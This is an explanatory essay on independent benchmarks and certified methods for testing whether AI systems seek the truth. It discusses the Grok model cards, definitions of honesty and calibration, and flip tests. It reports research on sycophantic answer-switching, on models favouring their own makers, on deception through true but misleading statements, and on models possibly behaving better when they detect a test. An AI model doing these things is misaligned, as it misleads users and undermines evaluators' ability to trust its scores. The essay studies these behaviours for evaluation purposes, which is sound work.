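# Shared benchmarks and certified methods for testing whether AI systems seek the truth

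## What is proposed and why

Companies that build AI systems often describe them as honest, unbiased or truth-seeking, and mostly run the tests behind those descriptions themselves. One proposed remedy is for outside organisations to agree on common tests of truth-seeking behaviour, certify the methods that testers use, and check the results that developers publish. Truth-seeking behaviour means observable conduct that tends towards true belief, such as weighing evidence evenly, stating doubt in proportion to the evidence, or keeping to an answer when the person asking would like a different one. The outside organisations would not decide which answers to disputed questions are correct.

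### One score in a model card

In July 2026 SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (also known as xAI), released Grok 4.5. Grok is a language model, a program that learns the patterns of language from large collections of text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared to its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

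Six days after that launch, SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), a document describing the model and its test results. In it, the company says that system prompts (standing instructions the model receives before a user's message) steer Grok towards honesty and "maximal truth-seeking". Under the heading "Epistemic Bias", the card reports a single score, a bias rate of 20.4% (lower is better), and explains it in one sentence. The test compares the model's responses "across opposing framings of the same question", and counts both answers that favour one side of a contentious issue and opinions offered where the model should stay neutral.

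Someone who wants to know whether 20.4% is a good result cannot find out from the card:

- which questions the testers asked, how many, and on which issues;
- how they worded the opposing prompts, and whether the truth-seeking system prompt was switched on at the time;
- who or what graded the answers (a person, or another language model) and by what instructions;
- how many times they ran each question, which matters because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions;
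- who ran the test. Footnotes elsewhere in the card credit outside firms such as Mercor and Artificial Analysis with particular coding and office-work results. The bias test has no such footnote, so presumably SpaceXAI's own staff ran it.

There is a further difficulty in the definition, which puts two faults into one number. A rate of 20.4% could come almost entirely from slanted wording or almost entirely from volunteered opinions, and a school choosing a model might mind one of these much more than the other. Nor does the card contain any rival's bias rate, although Musk's claim was a comparison with rivals. (It does compare rates of hallucination, meaning unsupported or invented claims: 0.98% for Grok 4.5, 1.14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.)

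The 20.4% figure may be sound, but nobody outside the company can tell, and the following month there was no new figure to compare it with. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still describes system prompts that steer the model towards "truth-seeking", but it no longer includes the bias test.

Each of the company's model cards has an honesty score, but the scores are hard to compare over time because they come from different tests. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) used MASK, a public set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model reports its beliefs faithfully. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) used "a modified version". By July 2026 the test had become "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That change is easy to defend, since a line spoken in a role is not an assertion, but for any given set of answers it can only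 lower the dishonesty rate or leave it unchanged. On this version, Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% and Grok 4.6 scored 1.90%. SpaceXAI corrected its MASK results five days after the August card first appeared, and the changelog entry names the test but doesn't explain the error.

Reporting gaps like SpaceXAI's are common. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting, says that published scores frequently omit the metric and often omit the prompting strategy, even though prompting is one of the largest influences on a model's performance. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public record of reported scores, treats every published result as a claim and every blank field as a claim that the developer did not make. By that convention, SpaceXAI made one claim about bias but did not make most of the claims needed to support it.

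### Benchmarks and methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines it slightly more formally as one or more datasets paired with a metric, which a research community adopts as its common framework for comparison. Regulators as well as developers now rely on benchmarks, according to *AI benchmarking* (2025) from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

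An evaluation method is the whole procedure behind a score, including the questions, prompts, settings, graders and statistics. Two developers can therefore use the same benchmark and still produce scores that should not be compared. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that the scores people cite together as evidence of progress are rarely comparable, because the methods differ.

A test's name can also mislead. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) gives an example from the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI had promoted for better visual reasoning. The magazine's writers found the model slightly better than before at working out when, where and by whom a photograph was taken, but the investigative group Bellingcat found it significantly worse than an older OpenAI model at working out a photograph's location. Both tasks draw on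 "visual reasoning". "Epistemic bias" is, if anything, a vaguer label, so two reasonable tests of it could easily disagree.

Truth-seeking is singled out because nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others, and language models now supply a growing share of that testimony. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, start from this point in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They also write that AI agents are not at present explicitly truth-seeking. A model might look up a citation because its training rewards accurate citations, without any independent drive to question its own picture of the world. This seems at odds with Musk's description of Grok, although he is ranking products and they are discussing what drives a system. The proposal concerns conduct because outside testers can examine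 it much more easily than drives.

### Four jobs for an outside body

"Independent evaluation" can mean at least four different jobs, each done by a third party, meaning an organisation that neither makes nor buys the system under test.

- **Maintaining a common benchmark** promises that different developers' models can face the same tasks under the same scoring rule; it does not promise that those tasks capture truth-seeking, or that every developer ran them in the same way.
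- **Certifying a method** promises that a test procedure meets stated criteria; it does not promise that any model does well on the test.
- **Accrediting an evaluator** promises that a testing organisation is competent to do the work; it does not promise that a particular result from that organisation is right.
- **Verifying a published claim** promises that a particular statement, such as a score in a model card, is correct; it does not promise that the test behind the score was worth running.

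A common benchmark would have let readers compare Grok 4.5's 20.4% bias rate with other companies' rates. A certified method would have dealt with most of the missing items, since any sensible standard would have to include the questions, the grader and the number of runs. Accreditation concerns who did the testing. A verifier would have checked whether the test really produced 20.4%, and might have caught the MASK error in the August card before publication.

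One of these jobs can be done well while another is done badly. A verifier could correctly confirm the 20.4% even if the test consisted of ten badly chosen questions, and careless staff could get a meaningless number from an excellent certified method. A badge reading "independently evaluated" is therefore close to useless until readers know which job its issuer did, and developers seem likely to prefer whichever one is easiest to pass.

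*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that all this requires relatively little new work. Leading developers already run adversarial tests, keep risk registers and write documentation, so the paper sees the remaining task as organising existing practice into a structure that third parties can verify and compare. That seems right for record-keeping but less so for truth-seeking tests, where the three versions of MASK suggest that even a single developer has not settled on one procedure.

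The usual argument for involving outsiders is that developers have a conflict of interest. The AI researcher Nick McGreivy, quoted in CJR, likened letting developers evaluate their own tools to "letting pharmaceutical companies decide whether their drug should go to market". The analogy supports independent testing, but the proposal is more limited, since certifying test methods is closer to approving the design of a clinical trial than to ruling on the drug.

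### Where the proposal comes from

The idea has developed over about five years. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed institutions for AI truthfulness, including bodies to certify systems before release and bodies to rule on challenged statements afterwards. They also recognised the main danger, that political interests might capture any official arbiter of truth and use it for propaganda or censorship.

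*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, called for independent evaluators who would publish reports on popular models. The reports would include the fractions of a model's statements that the evaluators believed were clearly true, debatable or clearly false, so the evaluators would still be ruling on answers. The essay also favoured having many technically capable institutions with different political affiliations check claims about whether AI methods are trustworthy, so that as many people as possible would have at least one checker they could believe.

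The version closest to the present proposal came in December 2025, when Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) outlined "epistemic virtue evals" ("evals" is short for "evaluations"). These would be an open suite of benchmarks for qualities such as calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and resistance to sycophancy (the habit of shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want). The maintainers would regularly publish leaderboards of the major systems in a form that journalists could use.

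Forethought expects this to work through a feedback loop. Test results would lead users to favour the systems that score well, which would give developers a reason to build more trustworthy ones. At present the loop is incomplete because users can rarely see for themselves how trustworthy a system is. Someone who gets a flattering answer cannot tell from that one conversation that the same model told the next person the opposite.

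Forethought gives three reasons to expect the loop to help. First, in AI "you get what you can measure", so a benchmark gives developers who want better behaviour something to train towards. Second, companies may do better commercially by maximising engagement than by helping people, and might in time find it profitable to nudge users' opinions, as advertisers do. Public tests would help users see what serves them and raise an alarm if manipulation turned up. Third, people could consult the rankings when they choose a system.

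These reasons differ in strength. The first hardly depends on users, since a developer can train against a public test whether or not any customer has heard of it. The other two work only if somebody reacts to the scores. Forethought concedes that most people will never look them up, so it aims at journalists and other opinion-formers, but it offers no data on whether their attention changes what developers do. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* makes a similar point about certification in general, arguing that its value depends on whether surrounding institutions can take it into account in commercial decisions. Large buyers may matter more than individual users, and one of the largest, the US government, already requires the language models it buys to be truth-seeking.

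The first reason carries a risk, because a developer who trains towards a benchmark may raise the score without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. Forethought proposes changing the evaluation methods from time to time. This would probably help, but it would make scores hard to compare from year to year, which is also why Grok's honesty record is difficult to interpret.

Forethought argues that a perfect test is unnecessary, because some attempt to measure these qualities must be at least somewhat better than none. However, its later essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of "trust lock-in", in which an early but mediocre tool wins wide trust and better ones cannot displace it. The warning is about tools that help people work out what is true, but a widely quoted leaderboard could become entrenched in the same way. The essay recommends systems that outsiders can audit, with records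 to settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It also suggests that organisations with modest budgets and good incentives could concentrate on public evaluation, which may cost less than building the tools.

A small prototype, *epistemic-bench*, gives some idea of what such openness would involve. It covers seven qualities, much the same as Forethought's, and for each it publishes sample questions, the number of questions, the scoring rule and a range of uncertainty. To test whether a model favours its own maker, for example, it attributes the same statement to different companies across 14 questions. All its model scores are labelled "demo", so they are not evidence about any real model. The page still fills in most of the fields that the Grok card leaves blank.

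### Vouching for the test

This proposal differs from a general call for fact-checking because the outside body would vouch for the testing and would not rule on disputed answers. Suppose a bias test asks whether a country should raise its minimum wage. The body could confirm that the two versions of the prompt differ only in the side they favour, that the grader applied the same rule to both, and that the testers repeated the question often enough to trust the average. It would take no position on the minimum wage. Unlike the certifiers that Evans and colleagues proposed, it would not certify the model as truthful. The certificate would cover only the test, so it would still be accurate if the model scored very badly for bias.

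This approach is attractive because people who disagree about the minimum wage might still agree on what a fair test looks like, and because anyone who wants to control the answers has less reason to take over a body that has no power over them. The restriction applies only where the answer is in dispute. To score a question such as the year Constantinople fell to the Ottomans, a tester needs a ground truth, or reference answer, which the benchmark's maintainer has to supply.

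## What counts as truth-seeking

A model that gives 1453 as the year Constantinople fell has matched the reference answer. It may have looked the date up, recalled it from its training text, or agreed with a user who had already suggested it. In the last case, it might well have agreed to 1435 too. Truth-seeking concerns how the model reached its answer, which can't be determined from one correct answer.

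Truth-seeking here means observable conduct that tends to lead to true beliefs. This conduct includes what a system looks up, which evidence it passes on, how sure it sounds and how it responds to objections. It must be judged over many answers, because a single right or wrong answer doesn't show how careful a system is. The definition mainly concerns the beliefs of the person relying on the answer, because researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs.

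Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models have no beliefs. They describe text generation as a walk through probable sequences of words, in which nothing internal separates a true continuation from a false one. That claim seems too strong for models whose training rewards factual accuracy, but the definition of truth-seeking works either way, because a tester can observe whether a model changes its answer after seeing contrary evidence without deciding whether it has beliefs.

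### Five ideas that resemble it

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the ground truth. It leaves out how the system reached them and how sure it was.

Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that honesty is always attainable, even for an agent with limited knowledge. Rewarding true answers in training may not produce honesty, however, because the true answer and the honest one are sometimes different.

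A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. It may still know very little. If half the answers in a set of yes-or-no questions are yes, a system that puts 50% on every question is perfectly calibrated but useless. A middling probability also doesn't guarantee an open mind. Evans and colleagues give the example of a speaker who has considered all relevant evidence and concludes that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. That speaker accepts that God may not exist but leaves little room for correcting the estimate.

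Political neutrality means favouring no side on a contested political question. A model that misdescribes both parties' budgets equally could pass a flip test, in which the tester swaps only the favoured party and checks whether the answer changes. A model that presents a settled matter as an open debate looks balanced but misinforms people. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a vocal fringe disputes it.

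The public uses "truth" in both senses. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that truth was the most common thing people asked for, but some meant hearing all sides so they could form their own opinions, while others meant being told unpopular facts without "censorship". A careful both-sides summary would please the first group but might seem evasive to the second. The US government's purchasing rule also uses the term, with its own legal wording.

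### Hard cases

In the table, "honest" has the narrow sense of stating only what one believes.

| The system... | Truthful? | Honest? | Calibrated? | Truth-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is right by luck and far too confident | Yes | Yes, if it believes its guess | No | No |
| is wrong but suitably unsure | Mostly, because it stated its doubt | Yes, if the doubt is real | Yes, if this is its habit | Yes, if it used the evidence it had |
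| declines every hard question | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Nothing to measure | No |
| says only true things, chosen to mislead | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| states a fringe view with full caveats | Acceptable to Evans and colleagues | Yes, if it believes the view | Depends on its stated confidence | Depends on how it treats the evidence |

A model can give a correct answer by guessing. Suppose it is asked who won a minor cycling race in 1931 and has no relevant information, but names a rider and happens to be right. An accuracy benchmark gives it full marks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) points out that ordinary right-or-wrong scoring also gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong guess, so it rewards guessing. A tester can detect the habit only by asking many such questions and comparing the model's confidence with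 how often it is right.

**Errors made with appropriate uncertainty.** A forecaster who says that rain is 30% likely has not made a mistake if it rains. How much doubt is appropriate depends partly on how the listener will use the answer. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) describe Norma, who has read the weather report and reasonably believes that it will stay dry. Bob asks her about the weather because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in rain. The evidence is good enough for Norma's own plans, but she knows she is sometimes wrong, so she owes Bob a warning that she would not owe someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

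Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements satisfies all three of their definitions. Besides truthfulness, they therefore want developers to aim for a higher chance that a system will state a truth when asked for it. Logicians similarly pair soundness (a method proves only truths) with completeness (it proves all of them). A benchmark needs some questions that a model should decline and some that it should answer.

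A true statement can mislead. Nejati-Mehr and her co-authors borrow an example from the linguists Coleman and Kay. John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. She says nothing false and nothing she disbelieves, yet John forms a false belief that she could easily have prevented. A shopping assistant that lists only a product's real merits misleads in much the same way.

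Evans and colleagues would let an AI system say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. They argue that a consensus is sometimes mistaken, and that a rule against dissent would make such mistakes harder to correct. Whether the system is truth-seeking depends on what it does next. It may well be if it describes the contrary evidence fairly and says what would change its mind. But if it repeats the claim unchanged after a user shows it that evidence, the caveat does not make it truth-seeking.

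Sycophancy can produce an even harder case, because it can affect what a speaker notices before she says anything. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe Suze, whose friend Jeremy asks whether his music is ready for a producer. She wants so much for him to be happy that she unknowingly notices only the good passages and sincerely concludes that the piece is great. Suze would pass a narrow test of honesty because she says what she believes, but she fails as a truth-seeker because her wish to please decided which evidence she took in. A tester who checks only whether her statements match her beliefs will miss this, but one who gives her the same piece under a stranger's name will probably catch it.

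### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues proposed a ban on "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. They wanted a standard that outsiders could enforce. A ban on every falsehood would punish systems for errors that nobody could have caught, and enforcing a rule requiring honesty would require finding out what a system believes.

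The evaluators first estimate the probability that a statement is false, using everything known at the time of evaluation, including facts that emerged after the system made the statement. The acceptable probability of falsehood depends on the setting and on how sure the system sounded. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still fail if its wording suggested near-certainty.

Evaluators then ask whether an AI system could have known better, given the information it had access to and what AI could do at the time. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it, UVB. If nearly all other sales systems would have described the hats more accurately or said "I don't know", the claim was negligent. Evaluators compare the system with others because judging each system by its own ability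 would reward companies for deploying weak ones. This comparison works less well if all sellers have the same incentive to make their systems exaggerate. Evaluators might then have to build a comparison system themselves, which could be expensive.

At no point does anyone have to establish what the system believed or why it made the claim. This has several practical advantages:

- A developer who wanted its system to lie could defeat an honesty test by making the system too opaque for anyone to identify its beliefs.
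- Training that rewards a falsehood while penalising dishonesty can lead a system to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". It would then pass an honesty test.
- A large system with many parts may produce a falsehood that no single part disbelieved, much as a company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat what her colleagues know to be untrue.

In each case, evaluators can still judge the statement itself. The drawback is that they give a random mistake and a profitable lie the same verdict, although Evans and colleagues leave room for later standards to consider motive.

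Someone must still decide how likely a statement is to be false, so the test is easiest to apply where the answer is settled. For open questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident answers in either direction and allowing suitably tentative ones.

### Truthful or only credible

In a critique of *Truthful AI*, Joe Collman objects to the term "truthful". Evans and colleagues apply it to a system that rarely states falsehoods. Collman replies that a standard cannot require even that, because it can only require statements to satisfy whatever process judges them. The standard therefore secures credibility, meaning few egregious untruths as judged by that process. Developers can comply most efficiently by optimising for credibility, which will usually mean telling the truth but need not. Calling a system "truthful" may lead people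 to trust it more than they should, including in respects that nobody tested. Collman thinks "credible" would probably mislead fewer people, though he treats that as an empirical question.

He also argues that checking explicit claims is not enough. In his example, a user believes that a system will output "Everything is fine" if there has been no nuclear launch and "Kittens are cute" if there has. The system has information showing that there has been no launch, but it outputs "Kittens are cute". Few people would dispute that sentence, but it gives the user reason to think there has been a launch.

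Collman sees three sensible ways to judge the statement, none of which assesses its literal claim about kittens. An evaluator could translate it into what it means in context, which is possible here only because the code is so simple. The evaluator could assess what the user came to believe, which is what matters but is much harder to do in general. Or someone could ask the system directly whether it has just misled the user about a launch. Evans and colleagues favour follow-up questions of this kind, which they call "truthfulness amplification". Collman doubts that users would ask them consistently, and a system that could predict its user's behaviour well could deceive only when the user was unlikely to ask.

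Caveats and silence can mislead in the same way. Suppose a system with an excellent record in chemistry says it has no idea whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. The user may reasonably infer that any danger is obscure or slight. If the system had strong grounds for thinking the mixture toxic, its answer did harm, although according to Evans and colleagues, sounding less confident always makes a statement less likely to count as negligent.

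Collman's larger worry, which he presents only as a possibility, is that a narrow standard could drive manipulation into forms it doesn't cover while raising people's trust. Evans and colleagues accept that their standard is narrow. They would also like systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes being clear, informative and well calibrated and not misleading people with true statements, but they consider this too vague to enforce. Vagueness is a serious problem for a rule that carries penalties. It seems less serious for a benchmark, because its designers can write the scenario and so know in advance which true answers would mislead John.

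The objection to the name also applies to this proposal. A certificate labeled "truth-seeking" could lead to the same misplaced trust, even if the small print limits the certification to the testing method.

### Recent definitions

Şenol and colleagues (September 2026) define epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to one's justification for them. An epistemically honest system asserts what it has good grounds for, qualifies what is uncertain and withholds what it does not know. By this definition, a model can be right most of the time through lucky guesses and still be epistemically dishonest. The definition is closer to calibration than to honesty in the narrow sense, because it compares claims with the grounds for them rather than with the system's beliefs.

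Their test consists of questions that a model should usually be unable to answer. Some are about invented people and places, others are about very obscure facts or about events after the model's training data ends, and the rest are about documents with the relevant value blacked out. Because the researchers switched off search and other tools, the test measures whether a model holds back when it should, but not whether it would look for the answer, which is a large part of what "seeking" ordinarily means.

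Marchal and colleagues, writing in March 2026, do include the looking. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals to do with knowledge without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information environment around it. To deserve trust, such an agent needs:

- **competence**, including the ability to judge how reliable a piece of evidence is and to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation;
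- **falsifiability**, meaning that it can set out its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold;
- **epistemically virtuous behaviour**, under which they discuss truth-seeking separately from honesty and truthfulness.

Their definition of truth-seeking includes looking for evidence against one's own picture of the world and revising core beliefs in response. This is the closest of the recent definitions to the one used here, except that it covers drives as well as conduct. Falsifiability is harder to test than it looks because, as they note, the reasoning a model writes out may be a plausible story rather than a record of how it reached the answer.

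Definitions of "honesty" vary. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) defines it as not seeking approval through outputs that the model's own probabilities indicate are false or misleading. Under this definition, an auditor could compare what a model says with its internal probabilities. Anthropic's description of the character it wants for its Claude models, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), includes "continually tracking the truth" and not deceiving oneself as parts of honesty. This goes well beyond saying what one believes and overlaps heavily with truth-seeking.

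In November 2026, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues called the usual definition too thin and proposed one based on trust. Under their definition, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in what they are doing together. This definition fits Mary's case well. It also makes honesty depend on the speaker's role, since a therapist who keeps her opinions to herself is not being dishonest. Society has not yet settled what role an AI system plays, so it is unclear which norms of honesty apply to it. A model card that reports an "honesty" score without defining the term could mean any of these things.

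### A working list of traits

For testing purposes it seems better to split truth-seeking into parts:

- accuracy on questions with settled answers;
- calibration;
- restraint, which means hedging or declining when the evidence is missing and answering when it is there;
- even-handedness, or applying the same standard of evidence whichever side benefits;
- resistance to pressure from a user who offers insistence but no new evidence;
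- inquiry and revision, which means looking for evidence against the current answer and changing the answer when good evidence turns up;
- candour, or not arranging true statements so that the reader draws a false conclusion;
- checkability, or showing the evidence and what would overturn the conclusion.

Some of these traits conflict. A stubborn model will score well on resisting pressure and badly on revising its views, so a tester needs to challenge it with both empty insistence and real evidence. Improving one trait also does not reliably improve the others. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a preliminary study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, identified seven aspects of truth-seeking and non-truth-seeking behaviour and found promising measures for six. It reported very limited transfer between aspects, and no single intervention except system prompt design worked robustly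 across them.

An overall score hides these differences. Şenol and colleagues combine restraint, avoidance of unqualified falsehoods and calibration into one number between 0 and 1. Among the 14 models they tested, LLaMA 4 Maverick scored 0.509 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.507. Gemma held back on 57% of the questions and LLaMA on 43%, but when they gave a flat answer, LLaMA's calibration score was 0.61 and Gemma's was 0.26 (1 is perfect). Someone who reads the stated confidence before acting on an answer would be much better off with LLaMA, while someone who mainly wants to avoid made-up answers might prefer Gemma.

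The combined score also favours declining to answer, because that is usually the right response to the test's questions. A model that declined all but a handful of the 3,000 questions would score about 0.75 or more, ahead of ten of the 14 models. The researchers ran a check with the missing information restored to the documents, but it does not count towards the score.

Any such total depends on its weights. Şenol and colleagues give 45% to avoiding unqualified falsehoods, 30% to restraint and 25% to calibration, and say these weights reflect their own judgement about which fault is most serious. They advise people who deploy models in medicine or law to set different weights in advance. A maintainer who published only the total would be choosing the weights for hospitals and law firms.

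## How truth-seeking behaviour is measured

Testers can measure some of these traits by comparing a model's answers with one another, without knowing any of the correct answers. Measuring other traits requires a reference answer for every question. The difference matters to an outside body that wants to stay out of disputes, because anyone who dislikes a reference answer can accuse the body of taking sides.

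Each measure also has a shortcut that lets a system pass without seeking the truth, such as approving everything or refusing to commit. These shortcuts largely determine which measures a tester has to run together.

### Flip tests for sycophancy

To run a flip test for sycophancy, a tester might present a business plan to a model as the user's own work, then present the same plan in a new conversation as a rival's. The tester repeats this with many plans and subtracts one approval rate from the other.

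Suppose a model approves 78% of plans when told the user wrote them and 54% of the same plans when told a rival did. The skew is 24 percentage points. Because the plans are identical, their quality can't explain the gap, and evaluators can measure it without judging the plans themselves. The skew doesn't show whether the model is too kind to the user or too harsh on the rival, but testing a third version that names no author would help determine this.

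A model that approves every plan scores 100 − 100 = 0 and looks perfectly fair. One remedy is to add some plans so obviously flawed that rejection is the right answer, such as one with a budget that doesn't add up, and check that the model rejects them.

One test in Syco-bench, a public four-part benchmark, measures how much a model favours an idea credited to the user over one credited to someone else. In the scoring that *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes, a positive result means the model is more likely to agree with the user. Syco-bench publishes each result with and without the system prompt from the provider's web interface, so readers can see how much of the behaviour comes from the prompt.

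Flattery often concerns matters that have no correct answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues built the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure "social sycophancy", meaning excessive protection of the user's desired self-image, and found consistently high rates across 11 models. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, found that the sycophancy scores of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash mostly changed little when the researchers switched the perspective from one partner to the other. But a model that flatters whichever partner is typing will also get the same score both times. Comparing the verdicts would be more informative, because it would show whether the model tells each partner that the other was at fault.

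A related test keeps the question fixed and changes the user's reaction. After the model answers, the user objects without offering evidence, and the tester counts how often the model switches its answer. Testers have used this "flip rate" for several years. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an early experiment in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?"

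A model that switches its answer when challenged may be correcting a mistake, so testers need an answer key to tell whether the switch is an improvement. *SycEval* challenged older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematics and medical questions, and counted sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases. The model switched to a correct answer in 43.52% of cases and to an incorrect one in 14.66%, so about three quarters of the switches left the user better informed.

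Models also sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the user. To exclude these changes, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replay each conversation with the user's objection and again with that line deleted, and count only the difference. This matters for some models. In part of their arithmetic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection, and an ordinary flip rate would have counted those changes as sycophancy.

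The main experiment covers eleven models and about 760,000 replays, with nine wordings of the user's line, some stating a contrary opinion and others only disputing the answer. On 240 short moral stories, GPT-5 mini shifted by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, but by only 4.7 points when the user mildly disputed its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the shifts were 13.1 and 21.7 points, so which model shifts more depends on how the user objects. Across ten of the models, the average rank correlation between opinion wordings and dispute wordings was −0.01 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). A leaderboard built on one kind of objection would therefore barely predict the rankings for the other.

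The choice of questions matters about as much. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 25.5 points overall, but by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its repeated answers were close to evenly split. That is a small sample, although the other models mostly showed the same pattern. A tester who picks clear-cut cases will tend to report a small shift, even though people who ask for advice presumably bring many unclear ones.

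On the arithmetic questions, where the correct answer is known, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A model can easily pass a pushback test by never changing its answers.

### Flip tests for loyalty to the developer

Forethought proposes the same design for testing whether a model is biased towards its developer. Testers change only the company in a scenario and check whether the model favours its developer.

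*Value Leakage* (2026) tests whether models' answers are biased for or against their own makers. Each model saw the same post, either with no company attached or tagged with one of six companies, and estimated the probability that language models would lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2035. Each model answered 3,000 times without a tag, 3,000 times with its own maker's tag and 15,000 times with the other tags. The estimates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not change when the tag was OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the tag was Google, a bias against its own maker.

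Swapping only the company's name works for material that could plausibly come from any company. It doesn't work for real scandals, since a story about Grok consulting Musk's posts makes little sense with Alibaba's name in it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, use statistics instead. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies to discuss them, using 25 prompt templates. Other language models then graded how favourable each reply was.

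A simple average would mislead, because one company's scandals may be worse than another's and some models treat every company more favourably. The researchers therefore estimate how much more favourably a company's models treat stories about that company than these two differences would predict, which doesn't require anyone to decide how damning a story should be. As a simplified example, suppose favourability runs from 0 to 1, and company A's models average 0.60 on stories about A and 0.50 on other stories, while all other companies' models average 0.52 and 0.50. A's partiality is then (0.60 − 0.50) − (0.52 − 0.50) = 0.08.

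| Company | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the last three are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model would score 1 only if it were wholly favourable to its maker and wholly unfavourable to everyone else, so realistic values are small.

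OpenAI's models show some bias toward the company in this test but none in *Value Leakage*, although GPT-5.5 was tested in both. The results are probably compatible, because excusing a scandal and forecasting a technology are different tasks, and a model could be biased in only one of them. A model card therefore shouldn't claim "no developer bias" based on a single task.

The test also has to specify whether the model is told who made it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred the company that matched the identity researchers gave them, even when that identity was false. Models told that they were "Kingo" strongly preferred Kingo's maker, Ramp AI, though both were fictional. Since developers usually state a model's identity in the system prompt, a test that leaves out the prompt could miss much of the effect.

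A model can pass Finke and Casper's comparison by playing down every company's scandals equally. A model that protected the whole AI industry from criticism would show no partiality, because all seven companies in the comparison belong to that industry. A model can also pass by behaving better when a test seems likely. The newest models were the least partial at all four companies with a clear effect, but the researchers can't tell whether the models have improved or become better at recognising tests.

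### Calibration and the Brier score

To test calibration, a tester asks for an answer and for the probability that it is right. The usual summary is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the stated probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

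Suppose two models each get 7 out of 10 questions right.

- One always says it is 90% sure. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong answer adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25.
- The other always says it is 70% sure. Each right answer adds 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

The two models are equally accurate, so the 0.04 difference in their scores comes entirely from overconfidence. The overconfident model does no better than one that gives a probability of 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

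Under squared-error scoring, a model that is right with probability q but states p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. Lower scores are better, so a model gets its best expected score by stating its real chance of being right. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property "proper", and Forethought specifies proper rules for its calibration test.

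Brier scores from different question sets are also hard to compare because of the term q(1 − q). A perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21, and one that is right 95% of the time scores about 0.05. A developer could substantially lower its model's score just by choosing easier questions.

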